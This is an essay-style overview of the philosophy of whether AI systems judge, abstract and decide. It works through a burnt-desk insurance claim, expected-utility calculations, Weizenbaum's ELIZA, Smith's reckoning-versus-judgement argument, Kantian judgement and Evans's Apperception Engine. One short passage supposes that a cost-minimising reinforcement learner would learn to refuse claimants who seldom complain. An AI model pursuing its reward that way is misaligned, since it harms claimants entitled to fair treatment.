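# Whether AI systems judge, abstract and decide, and what the answer means for mind and agency

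## What judging, abstracting and deciding are

Whether AI systems judge, abstract and decide is a question in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, which asks whether a computer can have a mind or can only behave as though it had one. For decades philosophers could ask this only about hypothetical machines, but AI systems now pilot vehicles, make financial trades and propose diagnoses, as Chai and Railton note in *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025). A person doing any of these jobs would have to see what one case has in common with others (abstracting), settle what it is a case of (judging), and choose what to do about it (deciding). Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether AI systems also do these things or produce similar output in some other way. They disagree partly about the systems themselves and partly about what "judge", "abstract" and "decide" mean.

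### One claim and three capacities

Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to handle claims on home policies. The policies cover "accidental damage", which the insurer's lawyers have defined as sudden damage that the owner did not foresee. The insurer receives an odd claim. A crystal bowl on a windowsill focused the afternoon sun onto a writing desk and burnt a groove into the top. The repair will cost £1,200.

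Abstraction is finding what different cases have in common and using it correctly on new ones. The insurer's files contain hundreds of claims for furniture faded by sunlight, which it refused because fading takes years, and claims for carpets scorched by a dropped iron, which it paid. The burnt desk and the faded furniture were both damaged by sunlight. But the desk and the carpets share a feature that is harder to see and matters more, which is that a household object concentrated heat on one small spot and did the damage within hours. The definition includes correct use on new cases because a system that groups the desk with the faded furniture, since both letters mention sunlight, has also found a common feature, but one that doesn't help.

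Judgement is settling whether a particular case falls under a concept or rule, or what is right in a situation. Here the concept is "accidental damage". The groove took an afternoon to form, perhaps several, so it is unclear whether the damage was sudden. The owner knew that the sun came in at that window but not what crystal does to sunlight, so it is also unclear whether she failed to foresee the damage or just did not think. Rereading the policy will not help, since the doubt is about how its words apply.

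The system then decides, by paying the claim or refusing it. Deciding is a separate step from judging, because an insurer can judge that a claim falls outside the policy and still pay it to keep a customer of thirty years. It can also judge that a claim is good and refuse it, hoping the customer will give up.

### Three uses of "judgement"

A judgement, in the weakest sense of the word, is a verdict. A system that returns "covered" or "not covered" has made one. Very little follows from this, because a program that answered at random would also make judgements, though about half of them would be bad.

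People also say that an experienced claims handler has good judgement, meaning she is skilled at applying rules to cases that the people who wrote them never thought of. More rules cannot entirely replace this skill. Suppose the insurer adds that damage counts as sudden if it happens within twenty-four hours. Someone must then decide whether the damage to the desk began on the first warm afternoon or when the first fibre charred, and a rule for deciding that would also need applying. Eventually someone has to apply a rule without another rule to guide them, which is why Kant thought judgement was a talent that people can practise but cannot learn from instruction. The skill comes in degrees, and one can test for it with unusual cases.

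In its most demanding use, "judgement" means an ideal of responsible thought. The handler meets this ideal if she considers the whole situation, cares whether she is being fair to the desk's owner, and answers for the result if she is wrong. A long run of correct verdicts would not by itself show that someone had met this standard.

Two philosophers may mean different things by "judge". One says that the claims system judges, meaning that it gives verdicts. The other denies it, meaning that nothing in the system answers for those verdicts. They have not yet disagreed. Companies' writing is ambiguous in the same way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use its AI systems, leaves it to people to judge which ideas to pursue and to decide whether to deploy a system. The reason might be that the systems still lack the skill, or that a person ought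 to answer for such choices whatever the systems can do. Better training could supply the skill, but it would not settle who should answer for the choices.

### Deciding in the thin sense and in the full sense

To decide, in the thin sense, is to select one option from several. Chai and Railton have roughly this in mind when they describe decision-making as a capacity to select and start behaviour by its expected value or by some other criterion. The best-known criterion is the expected-utility rule of decision theory. For each option *a*, it takes every state *s* that the world might be in, multiplies the probability of that state by the utility of choosing *a* in it (a number for how good the outcome would be), and adds up the results:

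EU(a) = Σₛ p(s) · u(a, s)

The rule selects the option with the highest total.

Suppose the insurer measures utility in pounds, and the desk's owner is certain to complain to an ombudsman if the insurer refuses her claim. The ombudsman would rule either that the damage was accidental or that it was not. Paying the claim costs £1,200 whichever way he would rule. Refusing it costs nothing if he rules that the damage was not accidental. If he rules that it was, the insurer must pay the £1,200 plus £800 in fees and compensation.

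| | Ombudsman would call it accidental | Ombudsman would not |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −1,200 | −1,200 |
| Refuse | −2,000 | 0 |

If the system puts the probability of "accidental" at 0.7, then:

EU(pay) = 0.7 × (−1,200) + 0.3 × (−1,200) = −1,200

EU(refuse) = 0.7 × (−2,000) + 0.3 × 0 = −1,400

Paying loses less, so the rule selects payment. At a probability of 0.5, the expected loss from refusing falls to £1,000, and the rule selects refusal. The two options break even at 0.6. If the insurer also counts a £1,000 loss for turning away a customer whose claim was good, the worst outcome becomes −3,000 and the break-even point drops to 0.4. The rule now pays a claim with a probability of 0.5, although nobody has learned anything new about desks or sunlight. The judgement is in the probability, while the utilities, which somebody at the insurer chose, reflect what the insurer cares about. The example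 is typical in this respect, since people still set most of the goals of present AI systems from outside, as Chai and Railton observe.

A much simpler program, with no utilities, could make the same selections. For claims with exactly these costs, the rule "pay if the score is above 0.6" gives the same answers as the full calculation, except at the break-even point, where both answers are equally good. Someone who saw only the letters sent could not tell the two programs apart.

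In the full sense, to decide is to form an intention for reasons. A human handler who decides to pay for the desk takes something about the claim to count in favour of paying, and she settles the matter on that ground. She is then committed, so she writes the letter and does not weigh the claim again each time she sees the file. If a colleague asks why she paid, an honest answer will give the reason that moved her. A tossed coin selects one of two options but does none of this. The expected-utility calculation is a harder case because its result varies with things that bear on the claim. Philosophers disagree about whether this sensitivity amounts to having a reason or only to behaving as if one had it.

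### Four kinds of system

The phrase "AI system" covers machinery of very different sorts, and an argument that tells against one sort may miss another.

A rule-based program consists of conditions that a programmer wrote down. It might pay a claim if the loss falls within the policy period, the form has a tick beside "sudden", and the sum is below £2,000. Anyone with the code can find out why a claim failed. The difficulty with the burnt desk arises before the program starts, because somebody has to tick the box or leave it empty, and that person does the judging.

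A network trained on labelled examples contains no such list. Engineers collect, say, fifty thousand old claims, each of which a handler has labelled "accidental" or "not accidental". They run the claims through a neural network, a large set of simple calculations that depend on adjustable numbers called weights. When the output differs from the label, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to bring the output closer next time. The finished network gives any new claim a score, such as the 0.7 above. Networks of this kind recognise handwritten digits and objects in photographs. Chai and Railton remark that people do not usually count them as agents, because they take no action beyond predicting and categorising.

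A reinforcement learner tries actions, and training adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. It can learn without human examples. DeepMind's program AlphaZero reached championship level at chess and Go by playing against itself, and Chai and Railton report its developers' view that it improved as they removed human input. An insurer could train such a system on simulated claims, with a reward for keeping costs low. The system would learn whatever pattern of paying and refusing claims kept costs low, which might be dealing fairly with claimants or refusing those who seldom complain.

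A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) describe the usual design in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. The model turns each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers. Each layer of the network then updates every list using the words that came before, so the list for "bowl" can come to encode that the bowl was crystal. From the final list, the model computes a probability for every possible next word. The software picks a likely one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Training starts with a large body of existing writing, and at this stage it rewards plausible continuations but does not directly reward truth. People or other AI systems then rate the model's responses, and further training makes the highly rated kind more likely.

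AI agents are language models that can take actions. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a university textbook (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), describes an agent as a language model plus a "harness". The harness is ordinary code that composes the model's instructions, runs the tools the model calls, feeds the results back as text, and repeats these steps until the task is finished. An agent at the insurer could search the old files, write to the owner for a photograph of the windowsill, check the policy and order the payment, with no person involved between the steps.

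OpenAI estimates that its agents now complete without human help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in November 2026 that models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding, as Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

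Training probably explains part of that gap. Developers now apply reinforcement learning to language models as well, so the kinds of system overlap. Rewards are easy to give where a computer can check the answer, as in code and mathematics. According to Newsroom America, the method is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a new line of research.

### Performance, mechanism and attribution

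People tend to confuse three questions about these systems: how well a system performs, what goes on inside it, and which mental words apply to it. The insurer can measure performance by giving the system a thousand old claims and counting how often its verdict matches a senior handler's. The question of mechanism is whether the system reached "accidental" from heat and suddenness, or from something that merely tends to go with paid claims, such as the length of the letter. The question of attribution is whether, given the answers to the first two, it is right to say that the system judged.

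In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. He argued that if the meaning of "think" lay in how people commonly use the word, one would have to answer the question by opinion poll, which he called absurd. In the game, an interrogator puts written questions to a man and a woman whom he cannot see or hear, and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead him and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as he did with the man.

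Turing's replacement question, how often the interrogator guesses wrong, is about performance, and in principle a number can answer it. It leaves out mechanism, because the interrogator sees only the players' written answers. Turing wrote that he was offering the game "instead of attempting such a definition", though later writers have often taken it for a definition of thinking. The replacement is attractive because people who could never agree on what thinking is can agree on how often an interrogator guessed wrong. But someone can accept the result of the game and still wonder whether the machine thinks, without having misunderstood the result.

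The insurer could likewise replace the question "Does the system judge?" with "Can an auditor tell the system's letters from those written by staff?" It could run that test within a week, but it would still not know whether the system had applied the idea of suddenness or relied on the owner's postcode.

Finding that out takes other kinds of evidence, which van Duijn and colleagues sort into three levels. Evidence at the behavioural level comes from tests alone, where a right answer may come from memory, if the test was in the training data, or from a shortcut. Changing the case can narrow the possibilities. If the crystal bowl is replaced with a wooden one, which cannot focus light, and the system still accepts the owner's story, it was not following the physics. At the representational level, researchers train a small separate network, called a probe, to read a fact off the model's internal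 activity, such as whether the damage was sudden. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but a powerful enough probe may have learned to work the fact out for itself, and the model may carry the information without using it. At the mechanistic level, researchers alter the internal activity so that it encodes "gradual" instead of "sudden", and watch whether the verdict changes. If it does, the representation probably helped produce the verdict. Van Duijn and colleagues consider this the strongest kind of evidence for claims about cognition, and they find little of it. For AI agents, both mechanistic evidence and evidence from probes are mostly missing, so most claims about what agents can do rest on behaviour alone.

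Behaviour can mislead in both directions. A system may have a capacity and fail to show it, as a child may fail a test because she did not follow the wording of the question. It may also succeed, but only in a narrow range of cases. Van Duijn and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, had to decode a simple cipher. It succeeded in 51% of cases when the hidden sentence was probable and in 13% when it was improbable, though the cipher was no harder, and a single average score would have hidden this difference. Newer models that reason step by step do much better, but the probability of the answer still affects their accuracy.

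Even a complete account of how an AI system works would not settle whether it judges, because that also depends on what the word "judge" requires. Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that the similar dispute over whether language models understand is partly about words. Goldstein and Levinstein, who focus more on a model's internal states than on the text it produces, mention but do not pursue the possibility that there is no fact about how our present concepts apply to language models, because the models may differ so much from the minds we know. The better question would then be how to revise the concepts. In that case, the insurer might know the system's accuracy on every odd claim and trace each step from the crystal bowl to the payment, and still have to choose whether to call the process a judgement.

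## The view that computers calculate but do not judge

Some critics would not say that the insurer's system judges, however accurate its verdicts and however well its engineers understood it. They think it calculates, which they consider a different activity. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, came to a similar view after watching people use a program he had written in the 1960s, and he published his case in 1976. Four decades later, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith made a fuller case.

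### Weizenbaum and ELIZA

Weizenbaum's program ELIZA held typed conversations. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns the patient's remarks into questions. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) quotes Weizenbaum as saying he chose a therapist because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. A patient who hears "Tell me about your allotment" does not conclude that the therapist has never heard of allotments.

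ELIZA read each sentence from left to right and looked up the words in a list of keywords. If it found several keywords, it used the one with the highest rank. "Everybody" outranked "I", for example, so a patient who complained about everybody might get the reply "Who in particular are you thinking of". Rules attached to the chosen keyword took the sentence apart and reassembled the pieces as a reply. One of Weizenbaum's examples was "I am very unhappy these days". A rule for "I am" could keep the last four words and return "How long have you been very unhappy these days?", even though nothing in the program represented unhappiness or the patient.

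People responded to ELIZA as if it understood them. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) quotes Joseph Weizenbaum's account of his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months. After a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room. The University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum* reports that therapists suggested using such programs for automated therapy, and that other people believed ELIZA had solved the problem of understanding language.

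Weizenbaum had expected some of this. In a 1962 article about a program that played five-in-a-row, he wrote that anyone who writes an "artificially intelligent" program sets out to fool observers, and that one could measure the programmer's success by multiplying the share of observers fooled by how long they stayed fooled. But he had not expected such a simple program to have such a strong effect. According to Berry, Weizenbaum thought this happened because most people know nothing about how computers work, so they can understand what a computer does only by comparing it to their own thinking.

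The episode is good evidence that we can learn little about a program from a user's sense of being understood. It does not show that no program understands, since users who are wrong about one program could be right about another.

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum distinguished deciding from choosing. Deciding is a computation, which someone can program. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* explains that choosing comes from judgement, which can take in non-mathematical factors such as emotions. His "deciding" is close to deciding in the thin sense, and his "choosing" to deciding in the full sense. The insurer's system decides, in Weizenbaum's sense, when it compares the expected losses and pays for the desk. Somebody at the insurer did the choosing earlier, when they set the utilities.

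Weizenbaum granted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and that some of these might be correct. He thought people ought not to give them such tasks, because the computer would reach its results "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". Greater accuracy would not answer this objection. He had written in 1972 that no human is responsible any longer for "what the machine says", which leaves nobody to argue with. If an insurer refuses a claim for a burnt desk, and the clerk can say only that the score was 0.4, the owner has no reasoning to dispute.

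This is a reason to keep certain decisions away from computers, but not a reason to think that computers do not judge. Weizenbaum's own wording allows that in some sense they do. Smith argued for the stronger claim that they do not.

### Smith on reckoning and judgement

Smith called what computers do "reckoning". In his sense, a system reckons when it works on representations that people can interpret as being about the world, but does not itself understand what they are about or hold them to account. Reckoning can still be extremely powerful, and Smith expected it to change the world. The term recalls Thomas Hobbes's 1651 line that "reasoning is but reckoning", which the philosopher John Haugeland identified as the earliest expression of the computational view of thought.

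Smith defined judgement as "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and said it must be appropriate and accountable to the situation. He compared it to phronesis, the ancient Greek term for practical wisdom. By "dispassionate" he meant fair and open-minded, not indifferent. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2026) quotes his phrase for the right attitude, a "dispassionate passion".

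The difference between reckoning and judgement depends on what Smith called registering the world, which means making sense of it as objects, properties and relations that one can think about and act on. The designers of early AI programs took this for granted and supplied symbols for objects, as though the world came already divided into them. The London Review of Books' *Insanely complicated, hopelessly inadequate* recounts Smith's comparison between a map of the islands in Georgian Bay, Ontario, and an aerial photograph. Someone using the photograph has to decide which outcrops are islands, a decision the map-maker has already made, and the number of islands will depend on how much detail she includes. Smith granted that neural networks, which start from something like the photograph, capture far more of the world's richness than the early programs did.

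Registering an object *as* an object takes more than picking it out. Smith's example is a computer instructed to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A. Just before it does so, a trickster swaps the stick for his own, and the computer copies the file onto the trickster's stick. *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (Keer, 2022) quotes Smith's diagnosis that the computer cannot distinguish a particular stick from whatever fits the description "what is in the drive". A system that took objects to be objects would know that the stick is one thing and the description another. If the description stopped matching the stick, the system would also know to give up the description, which Smith called deferring to the world.

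He argues that the system must care about the difference as well as know it. Here he follows Haugeland, to whom he dedicated the book and whose best-known remark is that computers don't give a damn. Krishnan (2020) places both of them, with Hubert Dreyfus, in a tradition that uses Martin Heidegger's philosophy of human existence to interpret computing.

### The argument, premise by premise

One can set out Smith's case in four lines.

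1. To judge, a system must hold itself to how the world is.
2. It can do that only if the difference between getting the world right and getting it wrong matters to it.
3. Nothing matters to present AI systems.
4. So present AI systems do not judge.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject a premise or mean something else by "judge".

Suppose a clerk has put a photograph of a neighbour's desk into the file by mistake. A handler who learns of this will throw out any verdict she based on the photograph, because she was trying to settle what happened to the owner's desk, not to whatever desk was in the file. Premise 1 requires this kind of accountability. A simple scoring network has no way to distinguish between the owner's desk and whatever desk is in the file. An AI agent is a harder case, because it might notice that the photograph shows an oak desk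 while the letter mentions walnut, and write to the owner for another picture.

Smith could reply that the agent has compared one description with another, and never with an actual desk. However, the handler also works from letters and photographs, and a good forger would fool her too. She does understand, though, that there is a desk she could be wrong about. That may well be a real difference, but such understanding is much harder to test for than whether a system catches the clerk's mistake.

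Whether premise 1 is true also depends on the sense of "judgement". If judgement means merely giving a verdict, the premise is false, because a coin toss can do that. If it means responsible thought, the premise is close to true by definition. If it means skill with unusual cases, the premise amounts to a prediction that a system will go badly wrong unless it holds itself accountable to the world. The early programs support this prediction. Hauser, in his review *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the sort of medical system that might suggest treating an infected kidney by putting it in boiling water, which would cure the infection but kill the patient. A similar program at the insurer might recommend bricking up the window. But these examples are little evidence about language models, which have learned from a great deal of text in which people don't make such recommendations.

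Premise 2 has some appeal, because a list of checks catches only the errors its writer thought of, whereas a handler who minds being wrong will think of new ones, such as whether the sun reaches that part of the windowsill in March. But a handler in her last week before retirement may no longer care about the owner, the insurer or the truth, and still check everything out of thirty years' habit and reach the right verdict. If caring is necessary for holding oneself to the world, her verdict is only reckoning.

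Smith could say that her habits are left over from a time when she did care. A critic can then reply that the system's habits are left over from its engineers, who cared enough about accuracy to train it on its errors. Smith answers that most computational systems "represent the world in ways that matter to us, not to them". So on his view the system itself must care, and it is not enough that the people who built it or check its work do. This seems right for responsible thought, since we do not call a person responsible because her teachers were. It is much less clear for skill, where premise 2 is probably the weakest of the three.

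Haugeland's reason for premise 3, according to Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, was that computers have no sense of self, and so no sense that an experience has enlarged or diminished them. He also thought that this limits their grasp of language, because some remarks make sense only to someone who has felt guilt, shame or embarrassment. Suppose the owner of the desk writes, "I should have known better." Read literally, this is close to an admission that she could have foreseen the damage, which would count against her claim. But anyone who has been embarrassed knows that people say this about things they did not foresee at all.

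A language model would probably read the sentence correctly too, since its training text contains many descriptions of embarrassed people. If so, Haugeland was wrong to think that a system must share a feeling to interpret it usefully. He may still have been right that nothing is at stake for the system. Smith held that every living creature has some commitment to the world. Schrier, in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, explains that this is because an organism that gets the world wrong may die. The claims system loses nothing if it is wrong about the desk.

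Someone might answer that a reinforcement learner does lose something, namely reward. A defender of Smith will say that adjusting a network's weights is not a misfortune. But people also learn from a burnt hand through adjustments in the brain, so the defender has to explain what makes the burn matter to the person who has it.

### Mitchell on language models

Smith's book came out in 2019, before ChatGPT, and he died in 2025. At a symposium in his honour, Mitchell quoted his statement that no approach to AI had begun to address what developing judgement would involve, and said that it "remains true today". She said that AI systems had since won gold medals in mathematics competitions, written complex code, predicted protein structures and conversed fluently, but she counted all of this as reckoning. A list of achievements therefore could not refute her by itself, and her case has to rest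 on what she thinks the systems lack.

Mitchell thinks language models lack, among other things, any need to register the world, because they receive it "on a silver platter in the form of human written text". This describes the desk claim well. By the time the letter arrives, the owner has picked out the bowl, the sun and the groove, and has connected them. If the owner had written only that a burn had appeared, somebody would still have had to think of the bowl. An agent that asked for a photograph of the room and found the bowl in it would be doing part of that work, although with concepts it took from people. People also take most of their concepts from other people. The difference, if there is one, is that a person can revise a concept that turns out not to fit the world, and Mitchell offers no evidence that models cannot.

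She also doubts that AI can reliably cope with situations outside its training. She borrows an image from a 2021 paper by Deb Raji and others, which retells a Sesame Street story in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. After touring its rooms, he finds a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside. Her doubt is about performance, so tests can provide evidence for or against it. METR found that models do worse at tasks that call for judgement than at coding, which gives her some support. But we would also expect this gap if models had the skill to a lesser degree.

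Finally, she says that chatbots talk about their beliefs and desires without having any, because they have no self for which anything is at stake. This repeats premise 3, and she presents it as her own view.

### Pamuk's objections and some replies

A handler with sixty claims to clear before lunch pays for the desk because the repair is cheap and she is hungry. She has not considered the whole situation or asked whether she is being fair, so by Smith's definition she has not judged. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, argues that such a high ideal excludes much ordinary human decision-making. Hauser makes a related complaint that Smith does not discuss what happens when people lack judgement, although racism and sexism existed in people long before anyone found them in algorithms.

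Smith accepted that people often fall short of judgement, which he called a standard to which human thinking should aspire. A defender can add that the hungry handler has a capacity she failed to use. A colleague can tell her to look again, and she may feel ashamed and do so. The standard applies to her even when she fails to meet it. I think this is a fair answer to the complaint that the definition leaves people out.

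It does not answer Pamuk's practical point. Pamuk argues that we need to know how often people judge well and what happens when they do not, and that removing the person might sometimes be better even where a decision appears to call for judgement. The desk's owner gains nothing from a capacity that the handler did not use. If handlers refused nine good claims in a hundred and the system refused three, the owner would have reason to prefer the system. Smith's rule was to use AI systems only where people will take responsibility for every inference and every piece of data. Nobody at the insurer could do this for a network with millions of weights, so the rule, taken literally, would forbid most of the uses that Smith welcomed.

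Weizenbaum has a better reply here than Smith, because his argument never depended on error rates. He could say that the owner is entitled to a reason she can dispute, even from a handler who is wrong more often. Language models can now give reasons on request, so the strength of this reply depends on whether those reasons produced the verdict.

Pamuk also notices that people tend to narrow their definitions of intelligence as machines improve. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, people took feats of mental arithmetic as signs of genius, but once machines could calculate, people came to regard calculation as mindless. Smith's definition might be another case of this, though he did not invent the standard to keep machines out, since phronesis is a far older ideal than the computer.

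Smith also gives no way to tell which tasks need judgement and which need only reckoning. Pamuk points out that a utilitarian would reject the division, because for her the right act is the solution to a maximisation problem and the rest is data. A defender of the division can reply that someone must first settle what counts as a harm to the desk's owner, which is a question about how a concept applies to a case. This reply shows that some judging is needed, but not who or what has to do it.

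Pamuk's historical objection is that calculation was displacing judgement long before AI, as critics of technocracy had complained. Weizenbaum would have agreed. He wrote that computers had only reinforced existing pressures, and he quoted Hannah Arendt's remark that policy makers "did not judge; they calculated". The University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises one of his stories, in which the people doing the reckoning were scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They did not feel that a moral objection was enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines instead.

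The history therefore doesn't refute the distinction between reckoning and judgement, but it does weaken the idea that this distinction separates machines from people. It also complicates any account in which AI takes judgement away. If the insurer's forms had already limited its claim handlers to ticking boxes, the system had little judgement to displace.

Hauser raises a different problem, which is that AI systems now help to make the facts a judge is supposed to defer to, such as credit scores. If the refusal of the desk claim lowers the owner's score with every other insurer, she really does have a bad score, and a handler who defers to that fact is deferring to an algorithm. Smith could answer that a good judge would ask where the score came from, but that demands a lot of a handler with sixty claims.

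### What would count as caring

Premises 2 and 3 both depend on the idea of something mattering to a system, which Smith's readers have found unclear. Keer could not tell whether Smith was sketching a specific mechanism or leaving a space for a future theory. In a comment on her review, David Chapman guessed that Smith's key observation was that we do not clearly understand what "actually caring about the world" could mean, but that AI systems entirely lack it. Chapman thought this both right and important. But if we do not clearly understand what caring would be, it is hard to be sure that a system lacks it.

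Schrier wrote in his 2021 review that no existing algorithm would balk at an impossible input or express moral outrage at an outcome, which suggests a rough test of judgment. A person might refuse to label an animal "cat" because the label would put it on the dinner menu, even though she knows that refusing would upset her host. Language models now refuse some requests and give moral objections. Either they have begun to pass the test, or expressing outrage was never good evidence of judgment. Most defenders of Smith would say the latter, since developers train models to respond this way, but they then have to say what evidence they would accept instead.

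Defenders of this view might argue that the burden of proof lies with those who think computers judge. ELIZA showed how readily people see a mind behind a few rules, and when the rules fully explain a reply, there is no reason to add that the program cares. This argument is decisive against ELIZA, because Weizenbaum could list everything it did. It is weaker against language models, because nobody can yet give a comparable account of how they produce their answers.

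Alternatively, a defender could propose a better test. Researchers could check whether a system reopens a claim it had settled because something about the bowl does not make sense, when nobody has asked it to and no reward depends on it. They could also check whether it gives up something else it is pursuing to get the desk right, and whether it does so in settings unlike its training. Experiments would have to determine whether models have preferences stable enough to show up in these tests. Smith could have accepted such tests, since, as Schrier notes, he did not rule out genuinely intelligent machines in principle. But premise 3 would then be a claim about particular systems, and someone would have to check it for each one.

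## The view that learning machines make some kinds of judgement

Immanuel Kant's definition of judgement requires less than Smith's, since it does not mention caring about the result. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant called judgement the capacity "to distinguish whether something falls under a given rule" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Aesthetics and Teleology*). A handler uses this capacity when she settles whether a burnt desk is accidental damage, and some writers think machines that learn from examples can use it too. The best argument for their view starts from a problem about rules.

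### The regress of rules

Kant's argument that rules cannot replace judgement is a regress argument. If the handler needed another rule to apply each rule, she would never reach a verdict.

Suppose the handler is unsure whether the desk's owner foresaw the damage. She finds a memo saying that an owner foresaw the damage if a sensible person in the owner's place would have expected it. Now she has to decide what a sensible person expects of a crystal bowl. Another memo says to assume that sensible people know whatever is in the insurer's safety leaflet, which warns against leaving glass in strong, direct sunlight. Crystal is a kind of glass, but the window has a net curtain, and it is not obvious whether sunlight through a net curtain is strong and direct. The insurer could set a brightness threshold, but someone would still have to decide where on the windowsill and in which month to measure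 it.

Each memo narrows the question, and handlers need only the first for most claims. But each memo contains words that someone has to apply to a case. Since handlers do settle claims, they must at some point apply a rule without consulting another rule.

A computer running a rulebook can still finish despite this regress. A program that compares a light reading with a threshold needs no further rule, because its circuits carry out the comparison. But it can start only after somebody has reduced conditions on the windowsill to a light reading, and that person faces the same regress.

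So far the handler has had both a concept and a case, and has had to fit one to the other. Kant called this determining judgement. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), he added reflecting judgement, in which a person has only the case and must find the concept. Suppose the insurer receives claims one summer for the desk, a sofa scorched behind a goldfish bowl, and a blind that melted beside a shaving mirror. The staff file them under furniture, pets and bathrooms. A handler who compares the three and comes up with the concept "damage by focused light" has made a reflecting judgement.

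Kant thought that reflecting judgement sorts plants and animals into species and forms all the concepts we draw from experience. Determining judgement, which applies existing concepts, may therefore depend on reflecting judgement. A claims handler who applies "accidental damage" relies on the lawyers who worked out the concept, and a machine that receives a concept from people relies on them in the same way.

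### Schubbach's judging machines

Schubbach's *Judging Machines* (2019) uses Kant's analysis to specify what type of judgement deep networks (neural networks with many layers) can make. His central point is that training establishes what such a network does, so nobody can explain or justify its verdicts by pointing to a procedure that someone laid down in advance.

The insurer's network, which learned from labelled claims, needs no memo about net curtains. When it scores the desk claim, it applies "accidental" without a further rule for how to apply it. This matters because the regress shows that something must eventually apply a concept without a further rule, and that a rulebook cannot do so.

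The network does follow rules, since it is a computer program, but they are rules for multiplying and adding numbers. A clerk could do the sums by hand and arrive at 0.7 without learning anything about when damage counts as sudden.

A more serious difficulty is that even a simple device can end the regress. A smoke alarm responds to burnt toast without consulting a rule for applying "smoke", and nobody thinks it makes a judgement. Unlike the alarm, the network has learned from many cases and can respond sensibly to some that nobody anticipated. This is judgement in the sense of skill, which is the most plausible sense in which to call the network a "judging machine".

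The claims network fits Kant's determining judgement better than his reflecting judgement, because the engineers supplied the concept along with the labels. The fit is not exact, since they supplied a word and examples of its use but not the lawyers' definition, so the network had to develop its own way of telling the cases apart. It cannot pass this on as a concept that anyone else could use, whereas the handler who thought of "damage by focused light" can put that concept in a memo.

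Kant also classified judgements under four headings, which *Unexplainability of Artificial Intelligence Judgments in Kant's Perspective* (2024) applies to neural networks. One heading, modality, separates "this may be accidental" from "this is accidental" and "this must be accidental". A score of 0.7 does not clearly match any of these until somebody sets a threshold for payment, so part of the verdict may belong to that person.

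Schubbach concludes that the judgements of deep networks need a new form of justification, which he hopes to specify using Kant's theory of knowledge. When a rule-based program rejects an insurance claim, the insurer can cite the rule and show that the program applied it correctly, but it can do neither when a deep network rejects the claim.

It could cite the network's record instead. If the network agreed with senior handlers on 96 of 100 claims it had not seen before, that would be a reason to rely on it in general, but a weaker reason to accept its verdict about the desk. The hundred claims probably included no crystal bowls, and agreement with handlers is weak evidence if the handlers misunderstood sunlight. Handlers have a version of the same problem, because each of them eventually has to say that the damage just looks sudden to her, though usually only after several memos.

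### The Apperception Engine

In his chapter of Kim and Schönecker's *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Richard Evans, a researcher at Imperial College London, describes the Apperception Engine, a learning machine he built that produces rules a person can read. He based its design on the first half of Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason*. "Apperception" here means combining sensory information into a coherent whole. The engine receives unlabelled readings and has to make sense of them. Evans thinks this requires treating the readings as signs of a world of objects that persist through time and change according to general laws, rather than just predicting the next reading.

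The test that Evans works through in detail uses fifty readings from two light sensors, *a* and *b*. Each reading is a shade of grey, coded as three binary digits and blurred by random noise. The readings come one at a time, and nothing marks which belong to the same moment. Kant's example of this problem is a person looking over a large house from close by, who sees the door and then the roof, though both exist at the same time. The engine has to treat each pair of neighbouring readings as simultaneous or successive. There are 49 pairs, so there are 2⁴⁹ possibilities, or about 563 trillion.

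The engine groups the readings into moments, uses a small neural network to place each shade of grey under a concept, and writes a theory, which is a set of rules about how things under those concepts behave. It does these three jobs together, and Evans matches each to one of the mental faculties Kant described. He matches the neural network's job to the power of judgement, which decides whether a case falls under a concept. So even in a machine built to produce explicit rules, a neural network rather than an explicit rule applies the concepts to cases.

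Evans derives four kinds of condition from Kant, which limit what the engine may construct:

1. All the objects must belong to one connected world, so some space must contain every one of them. Any ranking of their properties as greater or less must also be consistent.
2. A judgement must support each connection between readings. To see a jumper as clean and then dirty, for example, one needs a causal rule, perhaps that wallowing in mud makes clothes dirty.
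3. A particular reading must support each judgement. If the theory includes an object that no sensor detected, the engine has to imagine readings for it.
4. The concepts must form a system, so each must appear in a judgement such as "every sensor is either *p* or *q*, but not both".

The engine found two concepts for the light sensors, *p* and *q*, which distinguish a sensor's being on from its being off. It also invented a third sensor, *c*, and arranged all three in a ring, so that *b* is to the right of *a*, *c* is to the right of *b*, and *a* is to the right of *c*. Its theory has two causal rules:

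- If a sensor is *q* now, it will be *p* at the next moment.
- If a sensor is *q* now, its right-hand neighbour will be *q* at the next moment.

From the starting point that the engine chose, the rules give this pattern:

| Moment | *a* | *b* | *c* (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p | p | q |
| 2 | q | p | p |
| 3 | p | q | p |
| 4 | p | p | q |
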